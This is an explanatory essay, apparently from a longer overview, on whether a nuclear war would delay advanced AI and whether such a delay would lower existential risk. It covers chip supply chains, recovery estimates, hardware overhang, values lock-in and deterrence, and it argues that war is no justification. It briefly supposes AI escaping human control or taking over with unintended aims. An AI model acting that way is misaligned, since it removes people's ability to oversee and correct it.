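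ASML's lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, depend on a few suppliers. The mirrors come from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany, and ASML makes much of the light source in San Diego. A war between Russia and NATO could therefore cut off new machines and spare parts even if no weapons hit Asia.

Chip-making needs so many inputs that even moderate losses could stop it. If it needed 20 inputs and each had an independent 90 percent chance of remaining available, the chance of having all 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. This is only an illustration, because real inputs do not fail independently and engineers can replace some of them. But it suggests that a country could keep most of its industry and still be unable to make an advanced chip.

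Survivors could start with older chip designs, though, which need simpler machines. Many of these machines exist, and Nikon and Canon in Japan also make them. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, the neural network that started the current AI boom, on two gaming GPUs that would now seem primitive. A country that could make chips of that generation could do small-scale AI research, but it would first want chips for power stations, telephones and farm machinery.

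South Korea gives a rough idea of how long it takes to build a chip industry after a devastating war. The fighting there ended in 1953, and Samsung began making modern memory chips thirty years later, in 1983, with technology licensed from an American firm. Korea had rich allies and foreign customers, which the survivors of a large nuclear war might lack. But the survivors would know exactly what they were trying to rebuild, and would still have some of the equipment and some of the people who had used it.

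### Knowledge, model weights and surviving chips

Published research would almost certainly survive, because libraries and private computers in every country hold copies. This would spare later researchers many dead ends. They would know, for example, that large neural networks improve with more data and compute, which most specialists doubted fifteen years ago.

Model weights are just as easy to keep in the short run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a wallet-sized drive. People around the world have downloaded open-weight models. The most capable private models are stored in fewer places, and some copies might be useless because nobody had the decryption key.

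Storing model weights becomes a problem over decades. An unpowered flash drive can lose data within a few years, and even archival tape lasts only about 30. Somebody would have to keep copying the files and maintain a machine that could read them. The weights would probably survive a ten-year delay but might not survive a century of neglect.

Heat and use also wear chips out slowly, though pumps, fans and power supplies often fail first. Nobody knows how quickly accelerators would fail without new spare parts, but the table shows what share would still work at three illustrative rates of loss.

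| Share lost each year | Working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 86 percent | 74 percent | 54 percent |
| 10 percent | 59 percent | 35 percent | 12 percent |
| 20 percent | 33 percent | 11 percent | 1 percent |

Suppose that a tenth of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 survived a war and that 10 percent of them failed each year. After ten years, about 700,000 would still work. If someone gathered them all in one place, they would have around 40 percent as many as OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Technicians could slow the losses by running the chips at lower power and taking parts from broken machines.

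Those 700,000 would need about 580 MW if they were as efficient as the chips at Colossus 2, which is nearly three-quarters of the power San Diego uses. Hospitals and waterworks would have a stronger claim to that electricity.

Running an existing model would take far less power than developing a new one. A standard rack of 72 GPUs draws roughly as much electricity as 90 American homes, and could answer questions about medicine, farming and machine repair for a town or more. Someone would very probably find power for a rack, at least in countries whose grid still worked. So people might keep using AI through a long period when nobody could develop more advanced systems.

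### Whether civilisation would recover

If the war left no country able to make chips, the delay would depend on whether and how quickly people could rebuild an industrial society. Hardly anyone has studied this in depth.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks recovery is likely. In a passage quoted in *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, he calls a permanent collapse unlikely because New Zealand and south-eastern Australia would probably escape attack and the worst of the cold. The 2022 famine study partly supports him, because in its model Australia has more food per person than other countries even in the worst case.

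Luisa Rodriguez, who has researched collapse and recovery, also expects damage to be uneven enough for some populations to survive. She estimates that as few as 300 survivors might eventually restore the human population (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* adds that survivors would have supplies and memories that early humans lacked, but warns that all of this could be wrong because there is so little research.

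The essay on tail risk is the most confident that humanity would recover. It puts the chance of human extinction at one in a million if a nuclear war leaves the world short of food, and guesses that full recovery would be extremely likely even after a worldwide collapse. One of its arguments is that no country's first strike could destroy an area larger than about 3.4 percent of the world's urban land. This is reassuring for cities in general but much less so for computing, because the places that make advanced chips would fit into a tiny fraction of that area.

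The essay also gives only a 4 percent chance that a war with at least one nuclear explosion would leave too little food worldwide, even if people shared it. That figure is an average over possible wars, most of them small. In the forecasts it uses, such a war has an 11 percent chance of involving more than 1,000 explosions. If only wars that large could cause a worldwide shortage, each would have about a 38 percent chance of doing so.

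These arguments are mostly about whether people and some kind of civilisation would survive, but computing needs much more than that. At 2 percent growth a year, 300 people would take about 410 years to become a million, and even a million people could hardly support an advanced chip industry. A reader can therefore agree with Rodriguez about extinction and still expect computing to be gone for centuries after the worst wars.

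**Civilisation recovers only after a long stagnation.** Arturo Macías, who expected a pulse to destroy most electronics, thinks a large war would leave a poor world ruled by soldiers, and that people might need 2,000 years to face the present choice about AGI again. He offers no calculation. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that Europe did not collapse after either world war, nor China after its civil war and the Japanese invasion. This is a fair objection to the claim that collapse is inevitable, but western Europe rebuilt with help from an undamaged United States, and a large nuclear war might leave no undamaged country to help.

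Rodriguez (2022) makes a more careful case for delay in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, which now carries the label "outdated research". Rodriguez concludes that people could industrialise again, but perhaps much more slowly than the first time, because they would have less access to resources and would need to relearn crucial skills. The gravest danger Rodriguez identifies is extreme global warming, which could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers and hold humanity back for millennia. Nuclear war would not cause that warming, but a collapse might coincide with it.

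**Civilisation might never recover.** Mian and Pelopidas (2022) write about nuclear collapse on a planetary scale, and argue that people still poorly understand how the nuclear age could end. They focus on the capacity for destruction that governments have built, which is not direct evidence about what survivors could rebuild. The writer whose post quotes Ord is less optimistic than Ord about New Zealand, and perhaps about collapse in general, but calls the post a set of quick thoughts. One concrete reason for doubt, from the famine study, is that Australia and New Zealand would probably receive many refugees from hungry countries. Both countries also import most of their fuel and machinery.

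The evidence for permanent collapse is weak, mainly because many separate groups of survivors would all have to fail to recover, generation after generation. Long stagnation is easier to imagine because it would require only the loss of a few rare industries and of the wealth and global trade that supported them.

### Estimates for three kinds of war

The ranges below are judgements, not model outputs. Each estimates how long the world would take to regain its pre-war amount of working AI compute, and is meant to have about an 80% chance of containing the true value.

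| War | Time to recover | What would make it longer |
|---|---|---|
| A few high-altitude bursts, no cities burned | 3 months to 3 years | Loss of many large transformers, or escalation |
| Regional war | No delay to 5 years | Enough soot to stop the food trade, or fighting in Korea |
| Large exchange between great powers | 5 to 50 years | Long famine, loss of Taiwan, breakdown of states and trade |

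The estimate for high-altitude bursts assumes that Asian chip factories keep producing and that repairs to the American grid take months in most places. The upper end of the estimate allows for replacing many large transformers, which would take more than a year.

A war between India and Pakistan would hardly affect AI compute if the Los Alamos scientists are right about how high the soot would rise. If the Rutgers group is right, the worst versions of that war could cut food supplies by more than half in both the United States and China, and computing could easily take more than five years to recover. The height of the soot is therefore the most important unknown in a regional war.

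For a large exchange, the lower end of the range assumes that the chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea survive, that the climate cools only a little, and that other countries buy the chips. The upper end allows roughly ten years for poor harvests, the thirty years that South Korea needed, and some further time to reach the present level. There is perhaps a 5% chance that recovery would take more than a century, including a much smaller chance that it would never happen.

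After a large nuclear war, the biggest uncertainty in how long computing would take to recover is how people respond. Severe cooling might delay recovery by another ten or twenty years. But recovery could take centuries rather than decades if the surviving countries stop trading food, machines and skilled labour, which climate models can't predict.

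## Whether a delay caused by nuclear war would lower the risk from AI

The last premise of the claim is that a lasting loss of computing would make AI safer. In an early discussion on an internet forum, one participant asked whether an all-out nuclear war between India and Pakistan would raise or lower the chance of a "positive singularity", meaning that superintelligent AI arrives and turns out well for humanity. The participant assumed that the resulting change in climate would kill a billion people, but had not checked the climate research and suspected that the question might be too hard for anyone to answer.

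### The answers about India and Pakistan

Some participants expected almost no effect, because most AI research took place far from both countries. One added that the world already grew more food than it needed. That surplus would help little if harvests failed and exporters kept their grain at home.

Someone else thought that any large war would increase every existential risk, because governments would spend their money and attention on the emergency and frightened societies would take more chances with new technology. On this view, a complete halt to research is less dangerous than research that continues without safeguards. Someone objected that a complete halt would be almost as bad as extinction, since people would never gain what advanced technology could give them. The reply was that a halt would be temporary, and that twenty years without new technology would be better than a rush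 that destroyed everyone.

A more sceptical participant called the question pointless without a detailed model of how advanced AI would arrive. Knowing whether the war would slow the improvement of computer chips is useful only if we also know whether slower improvement would make a good outcome more or less likely.

The same participant raised the most important objection to the whole claim, that an event large enough to delay AI would probably change the odds of AI turning out well much more through its other effects than through the delay. Many people in the thread had judged those odds from the delay alone. The estimates in the previous section support the objection for India and Pakistan. A war between them might delay computing by zero to about five years. It might also starve a billion people and break up the world's food trade, and either could easily do more than a short delay to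 change who builds AI and how carefully.

*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* defines a risk factor as something that affects several other existential risks, whether or not it could cause extinction by itself.

In a related exchange, one participant thought that preventing nuclear war might raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. Another calculated that, if the chance of a nuclear war is 1 in 5 and the chance of a good outcome without one is 1 in 4, this estimate implies that a war would have a 2 to 20 percent chance of ruining an outcome that would otherwise have been good. The second participant found that range plausible, but warned that preventing a war might, on balance, lower the chance of a good outcome.

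The first participant answered that doubt about whether a war would do harm or good matters less than it seems. Suppose the odds are 2 to 1 that it would do harm, and that the harm and the good would be equally large. The expected harm is then 2/3 − 1/3, or a third of what it would be if harm were certain. The arithmetic is right, but the 2-to-1 odds were a guess, and the two sides disagree about them.

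### Why a delay might help

The danger from advanced AI depends partly on how much people have learned about controlling it by the time it arrives. If chips are scarce for ten years and safety research continues, researchers have ten more years to learn how to give a system the aims its makers intend and how to check that it has them. Governments also have longer to write rules and agree on inspections.

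*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of all other existential risks, and tends to raise it if the risk from AI is low. Delay can raise the total because a well-behaved superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. The paper adds that cognitive enhancement (making people more intelligent) could lower the risk from AI. A longer delay would leave more time for it.

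However, the same paper says that war and hardware overhang could increase the risk from AI. Its argument therefore best supports a delay that people choose in peacetime, and a delay caused by war needs a separate argument.

Some people hope that the war would teach caution. A commenter on an essay by Macías, discussed below, suggested that people rebuilding after hubris had destroyed their civilisation might develop AGI more carefully. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) considers similar "silver linings". Hostile groups sometimes cooperate when they face a common problem, as two rival groups of campers did in a 1954 psychology experiment. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War in the hope of preventing another.

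The historical evidence for this hope is mixed. The governments that founded the United Nations also went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, although they had seen what two did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself thinks wars usually cause more wars, and that the Second World War would not have happened without the First.

It is also unclear what survivors would conclude about AI. After a war over a border or an island, they would have learned to fear nuclear weapons, but that might not make them careful with AI. If the war began because one country feared a rival's AI, survivors would obviously connect the war with AI. But they might decide either that AI is too dangerous to build in a race or that their side suffered because it was behind.

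### What would happen to safety research

A delay makes AI safer only if people use the time for safety research. Suppose a war delays AI by ten years, but safety research falls to a fifth of its prewar rate during those years. The delay then adds the equivalent of two years of research at the prewar rate. If research falls to a twentieth, the delay adds the equivalent of six months.

Work on AI safety would probably fall sharply after a large war. Many safety researchers live in the same few cities as the AI companies, in countries that would probably be fighting. The survivors would have families to feed, and governments would have more urgent work for good programmers than studying the goals of future AI systems. Institutions would also suffer, because an inspectorate needs staff and a working legal system, and a treaty needs governments that still talk to each other.

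In the related exchange, one participant valued extra time in principle but expected the loss of clear thinking after a nuclear war to substantially outweigh the benefit of that time. They also doubted that anyone could usefully think in much detail about a technology before there was a credible programme to build it. If that is right, early years are worth less than late ones, and a war that stops AI research also makes safety research less productive. Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on the most capable models, so it needs some of the same chips as other AI research.

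The best reply is that safety research could continue on the models that survive. Published model weights would outlast the data centres, at least for a decade or so, and a few working server racks would be enough to study them. Safety researchers might catch up, because the systems they study would no longer be replaced every few months. This is plausible after a limited war that left universities open and electricity available, but much less so during a famine.

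In another discussion, someone suggested preparing AI safety organisations to survive a disaster so that they could continue their work afterwards. Another participant found the idea interesting but still thought a nuclear war would only postpone the problem and would probably leave civilisation less able to solve it.

### Hardware overhang

Algorithms can improve while chips are scarce. If they do, the same number of chips will produce a much more capable AI after the shortage than before it, and capability may jump when compute returns. The potential for such a jump is called a hardware overhang. It is dangerous because people would have little time to notice new abilities and respond.

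For illustration, suppose that compute normally triples each year and that better algorithms double what each chip can do. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year. Now suppose that a war removes most of the chips for five years, while algorithms improve at the old rate. Each chip can then do 2⁵ = 32 times as much as before the war, so once developers regain their old number of chips, they will have 32 times their old effective compute. That increase would normally take ln 32 / ln 6, or about 1.9, years. If developers replaced the chips within a few months at the end of the five years, they would make nearly two years of normal progress in those months.

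The size of the jump depends on how fast algorithms improve without chips. Researchers discover better algorithms partly by running large experiments, so a chip shortage should slow them down. If efficiency improved by only 20 percent a year, it would rise by a factor of about 2.5 in five years, equal to six months of normal progress. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the loss of researchers would slow progress further.

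The jump also requires chips to return quickly, which depends on what the war destroyed. If it wrecked the chip factories, new chips would arrive gradually over many years, and developers would use each batch as it came. Capability would then rise steadily from a low level, without much of a jump. A wide blackout is more worrying. Accelerators might sit undamaged but without power for a year while Asian factories kept making and stockpiling more. Researchers in countries with electricity would keep improving their methods, and when the power returned, a very large stock of chips would come into use almost at once. For a delay of a given length, the war that does the least permanent harm to computing could therefore leave the largest overhang.

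A forum participant who had raised overhang as an objection to destroying compute soon reconsidered, and decided that the effect depended on how much compute was lost, how long the loss lasted, and politics. They also saw some benefit in a world where only a few large laboratories can afford to build the most capable systems. Scarce chips would prolong that situation, but better algorithms would eventually end it by making capable systems cheap to train.

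### Who would build AI after a war

Survivors might also build AI under worse conditions. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects war to speed up technology through public spending, make governments more willing to take risks to be first, and cause hostility that prevents cooperation. Its main example is nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 money. Later conflicts led India, Pakistan and Israel to start their own nuclear programmes.

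The comparison with AI is reasonable, because a government that had just lost cities would probably see AI first as a weapon. It could pool the surviving chips in a single military project, which outside experts would have little chance to examine. The project's staff would also find it hard to argue for a six-month safety test if they believed an enemy was working on the same thing.

But a war might leave only one competitor in the AI race. A country with the only working chip factories and no capable rival could develop AI slowly without being overtaken. A minority also argue that an authoritarian government could enforce safeguards better than a democracy, a view the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions without endorsing.

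Neither reply is very reassuring. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own only four years later, and the Americans had not slowed down in the meantime. And a government strong enough to impose safeguards on everyone else could also exempt itself from them.

The people in charge might also come from countries that stayed out of the war. A participant in the related exchange wondered whether advanced technology would then be more likely to develop in a place such as Australia than in today's great powers. That could be an improvement if the country was peaceful and had time to think, but for a long time the country would depend on whoever still made chips.

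### MacAskill on the values that survive

So far "AI risk" has mainly meant people losing control of AI. The philosopher William MacAskill points to a different danger, that the wrong people will control it. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a nuclear war could destroy most of the world's liberal democracies, even without a nuclear winter. He guessed that liberal democracy had roughly an even chance of becoming the main way of organising society again once civilisation had recovered. He also thought that AGI was much more likely to go well if a liberal democracy developed it than if a dictatorship did. In the very long run, he said, this could matter more than the chance that the war causes extinction.

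MacAskill's argument depends on two further ideas. The first is that progress does not automatically produce good values. His main example is the abolition of slavery. Campaigns against slavery were largely confined to Britain, France and the United States, and petitions in the Netherlands, which he calls in some sense the first modern economy, attracted hardly any signatures. He concludes that a society could have reached today's level of technology with slavery still widespread.

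The other idea is lock-in, the possibility that whoever controls very advanced AI will make their values permanent. MacAskill asks his listeners to imagine ancient Romans building AGI. Even if the machines obeyed them perfectly, the result could be terrible, because the Romans accepted slavery. If future computer programs can suffer, a society with those values might create enormous numbers of them as property.

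He also gives arguments against his own view. There may be moral truths that any sufficiently informed society would discover, just as it would discover the same chemistry. And in a very rich future, people who care about others could make deals with those who don't without giving up much.

In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) accepts that a war could do this kind of harm but thinks that MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, who made a similar argument in 2015, are too confident. In the post's scenario, a country that is losing the race to superintelligence starts a war out of fear, and the war escalates until fewer than a billion people are left alive. OscarD expects democracies to survive such a war better than other states, and later civilisation to be democratic, though probably less so than today. The famine study gives some support to the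 first point, because its best-fed country, Australia, is a democracy.

In the post, OscarD also estimates how often democracy has arisen independently. OscarD had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, compile and score 74 major civilisations, quickly checked the doubtful cases by hand, and found about four: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala, in what is now Mexico. If a few dozen independent states remained after a collapse, OscarD would expect at least one to develop some democratic elements, but calls this weak evidence. It also doesn't answer MacAskill's question, which was whether democracy would be the main form of government. One democracy among forty dictatorships would probably not decide how the world used AI.

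OscarD ends up close to MacAskill on the most important point here, that even if good values would eventually return, they might not return before AGI. The order of recovery therefore matters. A society that is harsh for only fifty years could build AGI in the fortieth and make its harshness permanent. *Odds of recovering values after collapse* distinguishes the chance that technology recovers from the chance that values recover once technology has. If the first is 90 percent and the second 50 percent, there is a 45 percent chance that both recover and a 45 percent chance that people regain the ability to build AGI without regaining the values. The post counts individualism and secularism as good values, which many people would not, so readers could give very different answers to its question.

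The essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* criticizes this line of thought, arguing that when an analysis shows a well-understood danger to be small, people move on to one that nobody can measure, such as the effect of a war on the values of future AI. It adds that anyone who cares about those values could influence them more cheaply by working on AI directly. That may well be good advice about where to spend money, but it does not reduce the effect a war would have on those values.

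People discussing the essay disagreed widely about the risk of lock-in. One commenter did not think lock-in was a remote possibility if the Chinese Communist Party led the world to AGI. Another participant in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* would not be surprised if the chance of a lock-in caused by nuclear war was below one in 100 million this century. That guess is hard to defend. The essay's forecasts give a 29 percent chance of a nuclear attack before 2050. Combined with the 11 percent chance, mentioned earlier, of more than 1,000 explosions, that makes the chance of a very large war about 3 percent. For the guess to be right, such a war would need to have less than a one in three million chance of leading to a lock-in, and nobody understands politics after a nuclear war well enough to be that sure.

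### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how much safer a war would have to make AI. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Let *r* be the existential risk from AI if there is no war, *c* the chance that the war causes a permanent collapse, and *s* the existential risk from AI if civilisation recovers. The war lowers total existential risk only if

*c* + (1 − *c*)*s* < *r*

or, rearranged,

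*s* < (*r* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

If AI carries a 10 percent risk without a war and the war has a 2 percent chance of causing a permanent collapse, *s* must be below 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2 percent. The delay would have to remove nearly a fifth of the risk from AI to break even, not counting the people killed in the war. The table gives the break-even value of *s* for other assumptions.

| AI risk without a war | 0.5% chance of permanent collapse | 2% chance | 5% chance |
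|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.5% | 1.0% | Cannot break even |
| 10% | 9.5% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 49.7% | 49.0% | 47.4% |

In 2022 MacAskill put the chance that AI with unintended aims would take over at about 3 percent. If he is right, the delay would have to remove two-thirds of that danger for a war to lower existential risk. If the chance is 50 percent, a slight reduction would be enough. By this calculation alone, someone very pessimistic about AI could conclude that a war would lower existential risk. But the calculation leaves out several factors, nearly all of which count against the war.

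One is uncertainty about *s*. Suppose the risk from AI is 10 percent without a war, and a war would either halve it, through delay and caution, or double it, through mistrust and military control. If the two are equally likely, the average risk is 12.5 percent, which is worse than without a war, because doubling adds 10 points and halving removes only 5. The chance of halving would have to be about 79 percent to bring the average down to 8.2 percent. The arguments above don't justify anything close to that much confidence.

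Another is MacAskill's point about values. Suppose that an authoritarian state has a 25 percent chance of controlling AGI without a war and a 50 percent chance after one, and that a future under its control is worth half as much as a free one. Without a war, the expected value of the future is 0.9 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5), or about 79 percent of the best case. With a war, it is lower even if the war removes all risk of losing control of AI: 0.98 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 74 percent. If the authoritarian future is worth four-fifths as much as the free one, the war would have to cut the AI risk from 10 percent to about 3 percent to break even.

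The comparison must also include the people the war kills. A war that kills a tenth of humanity causes as many expected deaths as a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone. If the Rutgers group is right about soot, 250 fairly small weapons used by India and Pakistan could leave more than a tenth of the world without food. Such a war would probably delay AI by a few years at most, so it could hardly remove the whole danger from AI. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would give these deaths less weight compared with extinction, but would have to give MacAskill's point more weight.

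### Macías's case for hurrying

Arturo Macías draws the opposite conclusion from the danger of nuclear war, arguing that the world needs advanced AI as soon as possible. In *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* (2023), he starts from the observation that a small yearly risk adds up to a large one over time. He adds that other crises raise the risk of nuclear war, because a financial crash or a failed harvest can lead to a conventional war, which can turn nuclear.

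Macías sees two ways out. The first is for the world to become gradually more peaceful, as it seemed to be doing for some decades while countries grew rich from skills and technology rather than conquered land, and their elites traded and mixed with one another. He thinks Putin's and Xi's concentration of power since the mid-2010s has shown how easily this trend can reverse. The second is AGI, which could predict the results of policies better than any official. He expects people to accept its proposals as fair because it would not belong to any human group. It could then solve what he regards as the hardest alignment problem, which is aligning human groups with one another.

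Macías added in the comments that one of the military regimes he expects after a nuclear war would eventually build AGI for war, so the present democratic world is the best version of humanity that will ever have the chance to build it. This resembles MacAskill's worry about values, but Macías takes it as a reason to hurry. He ends his essay by saying that humanity should "recklessly gamble for resurrection".

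Critics first disputed the claim that nuclear war is an existential risk. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), a journal article, classes it as a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. A commenter on *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* asked how the other 20 percent of humanity would die if a war killed 80 percent, and called nuclear war a very minor existential risk compared with continuing AI research. Macías conceded that even the worst war would leave survivors, but argued instead that no open society would survive.

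Another critic pointed out that the argument about accumulating risk also applies to AI. A 0.5 percent yearly chance of nuclear war comes to about 14 percent over thirty years, and AI might easily be more dangerous over the same period. The critic agreed that a nuclear war would make the world poorer and more warlike, but would gladly accept ten more years of nuclear risk in exchange for ten more years of safety research. The critic proposed pausing for a few years to set up regulation, then developing AI more slowly and carefully for a decade.

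One reader who liked Macías's argument asked for a spreadsheet comparing the yearly risk of nuclear war with the yearly benefit of safety research. A rough version could assume a 0.5 percent chance of war each year and a 2 percent chance that a war causes permanent collapse, so each year of waiting adds 0.01 percentage points of existential risk. If AI carries a 10 percent risk, a year of safety research has to lower it only to 9.99 percent to make the wait worthwhile.

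Macías could fairly object that this ignores the damage a war does to later AI development. Suppose a war would also double the risk from AI to 20 percent. Total risk after a war would then be 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.20, or 21.6 percent, which is 11.6 percentage points higher than without one. At a 0.5 percent yearly chance of war, each year of waiting would add about 0.06 points of risk. A year of safety research could plausibly reduce the risk by that much. The calculation also favours Macías by assuming that AGI would end the nuclear danger at once. The comparison is closer if it counts the lives of people alive today, since a war could kill billions of them without being existential, but AI that escaped human control could kill everyone.

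The assumption that AGI would end the danger is doubtful. When a critic suggested improving democratic institutions instead, Macías asked how anyone would export them to Russia, China and North Korea against the will of their rulers. The same question applies to government by AI. Rulers who refuse to hold elections would be very unlikely to hand their decisions to an AI, especially one built by a rival. The race to build AGI might also make war more likely long before AGI could bring peace.

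Macías's remaining argument is based on the lack of any sign of other civilisations or their AI in the galaxy. If AI often destroyed the civilisations that built it, he reasons, the AI would survive and spread through space, and people would see signs of it. Nuclear war would leave no visible signs, so he argues that their absence suggests nuclear war is the greater danger. A critic replied that an AI expanding at close to the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as its light did, so most civilisations would see no sign of it until shortly before it reached them. The absence of signs is therefore poor evidence about which danger is greater.

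### No justification for war

A possible delay to AI does not justify causing, helping to start, or welcoming a nuclear war. The war would certainly kill people and could easily make AI more dangerous, while the benefit is speculative. Center on Long-Term Risk goes further and says that people should never support catastrophes, even if a calculation favoured them. It argues that many others care deeply about preventing such disasters, and that anyone who wants to improve the future should look for ways that respect what those people value. The essay takes this position even though its author is mainly concerned with reducing suffering and doubts that preventing every catastrophe serves that aim.

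Hoping for a nuclear war would also make it harder to make AI safe. Almost every plan for doing so requires rival governments to trust each other enough to share information and accept limits, and governments would be least likely to trust help from people known to hope for such a war. If a delay is worth having, governments and companies can agree to slow down without a war that would kill researchers, inspectors and many other people.

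## Planning for nuclear war and AI risk together

Nuclear war and AI are not independent risks. A war would change how AI develops, and rapid progress in AI could help to start a war. People who plan against catastrophes often give the two risks separate probabilities and budgets. A planner who overlooks AI's effect on the risk of war may underestimate that risk in the years when AI advances fastest.

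### How rapid AI progress could lead to war

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about catastrophic risk, expects the danger of all-out war to rise once AI automates much of scientific and military research. He begins with a crude estimate, assuming we know only that such fast change will upset the present balance and that it is as likely to cut the yearly chance of nuclear war to a tenth as to multiply it by ten. If the chance is now 0.5 percent a year, it becomes either 0.05 or 5 percent. The average is about 2.5 percent, five times the present figure.

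Cotton-Barratt draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why wars happen. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that rational governments may still fail to reach one because one side cannot trust the other's promises, because one side knows something the other does not, or because they are fighting over something they cannot divide. Cotton-Barratt agrees with Fearon that indivisible goods rarely cause wars, but thinks AI could worsen the other two problems.

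Governments keep many promises because they will have to deal with each other again and can punish a breach. A country far ahead in military technology might soon be too strong to punish. Even if it sincerely promised to leave its rivals alone, they would have no way to enforce the promise. A government that was falling behind might then prefer war now, while it could still retaliate, to submission in two years. The leading country could also have a reason to attack if new weapons favoured whoever struck first.

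A government cannot reveal a secret weapon without helping its rivals to copy or counter it. This hidden information leads rivals to underestimate the government's strength and refuse concessions they would otherwise make. Faster research would produce more such secrets and make each one more valuable.

Leaders may also misjudge the situation. They would have to decide under great stress, about technology few of their advisers understood, with no similar crisis to learn from. A leader could start a war because they wrongly believed a rival was about to become unbeatable. Cotton-Barratt hopes moral horror at nuclear war would hold people back, but he would not count on it. He also expects fear to strengthen national pride, which could lead governments to reject a good agreement because it limited their sovereignty.

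RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which describes an exercise about China reaching AGI before any American company, provides a little evidence that such beliefs matter. Participants' views on how much the first country would gain affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. A president may act differently from people in an exercise.

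RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, each side chooses once whether to cooperate or sabotage. Both would grow richest by cooperating, but whatever one side does, the other does better by sabotaging, so both sabotage. Players who expect many rounds can often do better, because each can punish the other's sabotage in the next round. Cotton-Barratt worries about promises because rapid AI progress might convince governments that there will be no next round.

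Cotton-Barratt proposes several remedies. Researchers could work out the strategic situation in advance and explain it to decision-makers, so that fewer of them act on false beliefs. People could present AI as a problem that all countries face together. Governments could agree early on how to share both the power and the material benefits of AI, because some leaders value power for its own sake and would not accept money instead. Developers could prioritize AI tools that make war less likely, such as those that help inspectors check whether a country is keeping an agreement. He expects the danger to rise before such tools are good enough and trusted enough to help.

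One reader doubted that explanations and appeals to unity would achieve much, noting that in pandemics, practical support has done far more than trying to change people's beliefs. Cotton-Barratt replied that a pandemic campaign has to reach the whole public, whereas a nuclear decision involves a few people who may be more open to argument. That is plausible, but it makes the agreements on sharing power look more valuable than the explanations, because a leader can fully understand a commitment problem and still face it.

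Cotton-Barratt thinks a nuclear war would be unlikely to do good by stopping dangerous AI. He expects that people would keep most of their technology and that the surviving powers would rush more to build powerful AI.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive AGI

The argument about promises assumes that a country with AGI could escape retaliation. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, question this. Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to destroy its attacker even after absorbing a nuclear attack, known as a second strike. If AGI leaves that ability intact, they argue, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world, because it still could not safely invade a nuclear power.

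The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has claimed that superintelligent AI could locate a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with vast numbers of small drones. Goldstein and Salib accept that this could happen but give reasons for doubt. Nuclear weapons are simple by modern standards, and they aren't connected to a network that someone could use to hack them. Many American weapons are on submarines hundreds of feet down in a very large ocean, and seawater limits the distance at which even a superintelligent AI could detect them by sound. The systems that transmit launch orders may be an easier target.

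The Modern War Institute at West Point adds that AI would help hide weapons as well as find them. AI could insert false images into a satellite feed, and swarms of underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine. In Ukraine, both armies already use decoys that copy the heat and radar signals of real equipment. The institute therefore expects the old contest between hiding and finding to speed up, with neither side keeping a decisive lead for long.

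This makes a disarming strike less likely to succeed, but a government could still act on a mistaken belief about its vulnerability. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic test on paper filters, and some American officials still refused to believe the result. The institute points out that there would be no equivalent way to detect a rival's first superintelligence. Uncertainty could make leaders cautious about attacking, since they might miss some of the enemy's weapons, or it could lead them to build more of their own and spy more aggressively.

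Goldstein and Salib are particularly worried about what governments might do to protect their arsenals. As far as the public knows, only the president can authorise a launch in the United States. If the government feared assassination by drones, it might give that authority to more people. Other countries might build "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically unless someone regularly stops them. Either step would make deterrence more robust against AGI, but it would also make an accidental or unauthorised war more likely. Russia reportedly still has a partly automatic system from Soviet times, and North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

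Nuclear deterrence also has limits that AGI would not remove. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own destruction over that war. A country with AGI might win such conventional wars easily and start more of them. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if deterrence holds, a United States that lost the AGI race would lose much of its influence abroad but could still defend its territory. A government that believed this would have less reason to risk nuclear war to avoid losing the race.

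### Riding out the transition

During the Cold War, strategists spoke of forces that could "ride out" an attack and still retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a huge and lasting advantage, endangers the United States itself. Under their strategy, the country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produce them. The aim is to avoid disaster while the race goes on and keep future leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

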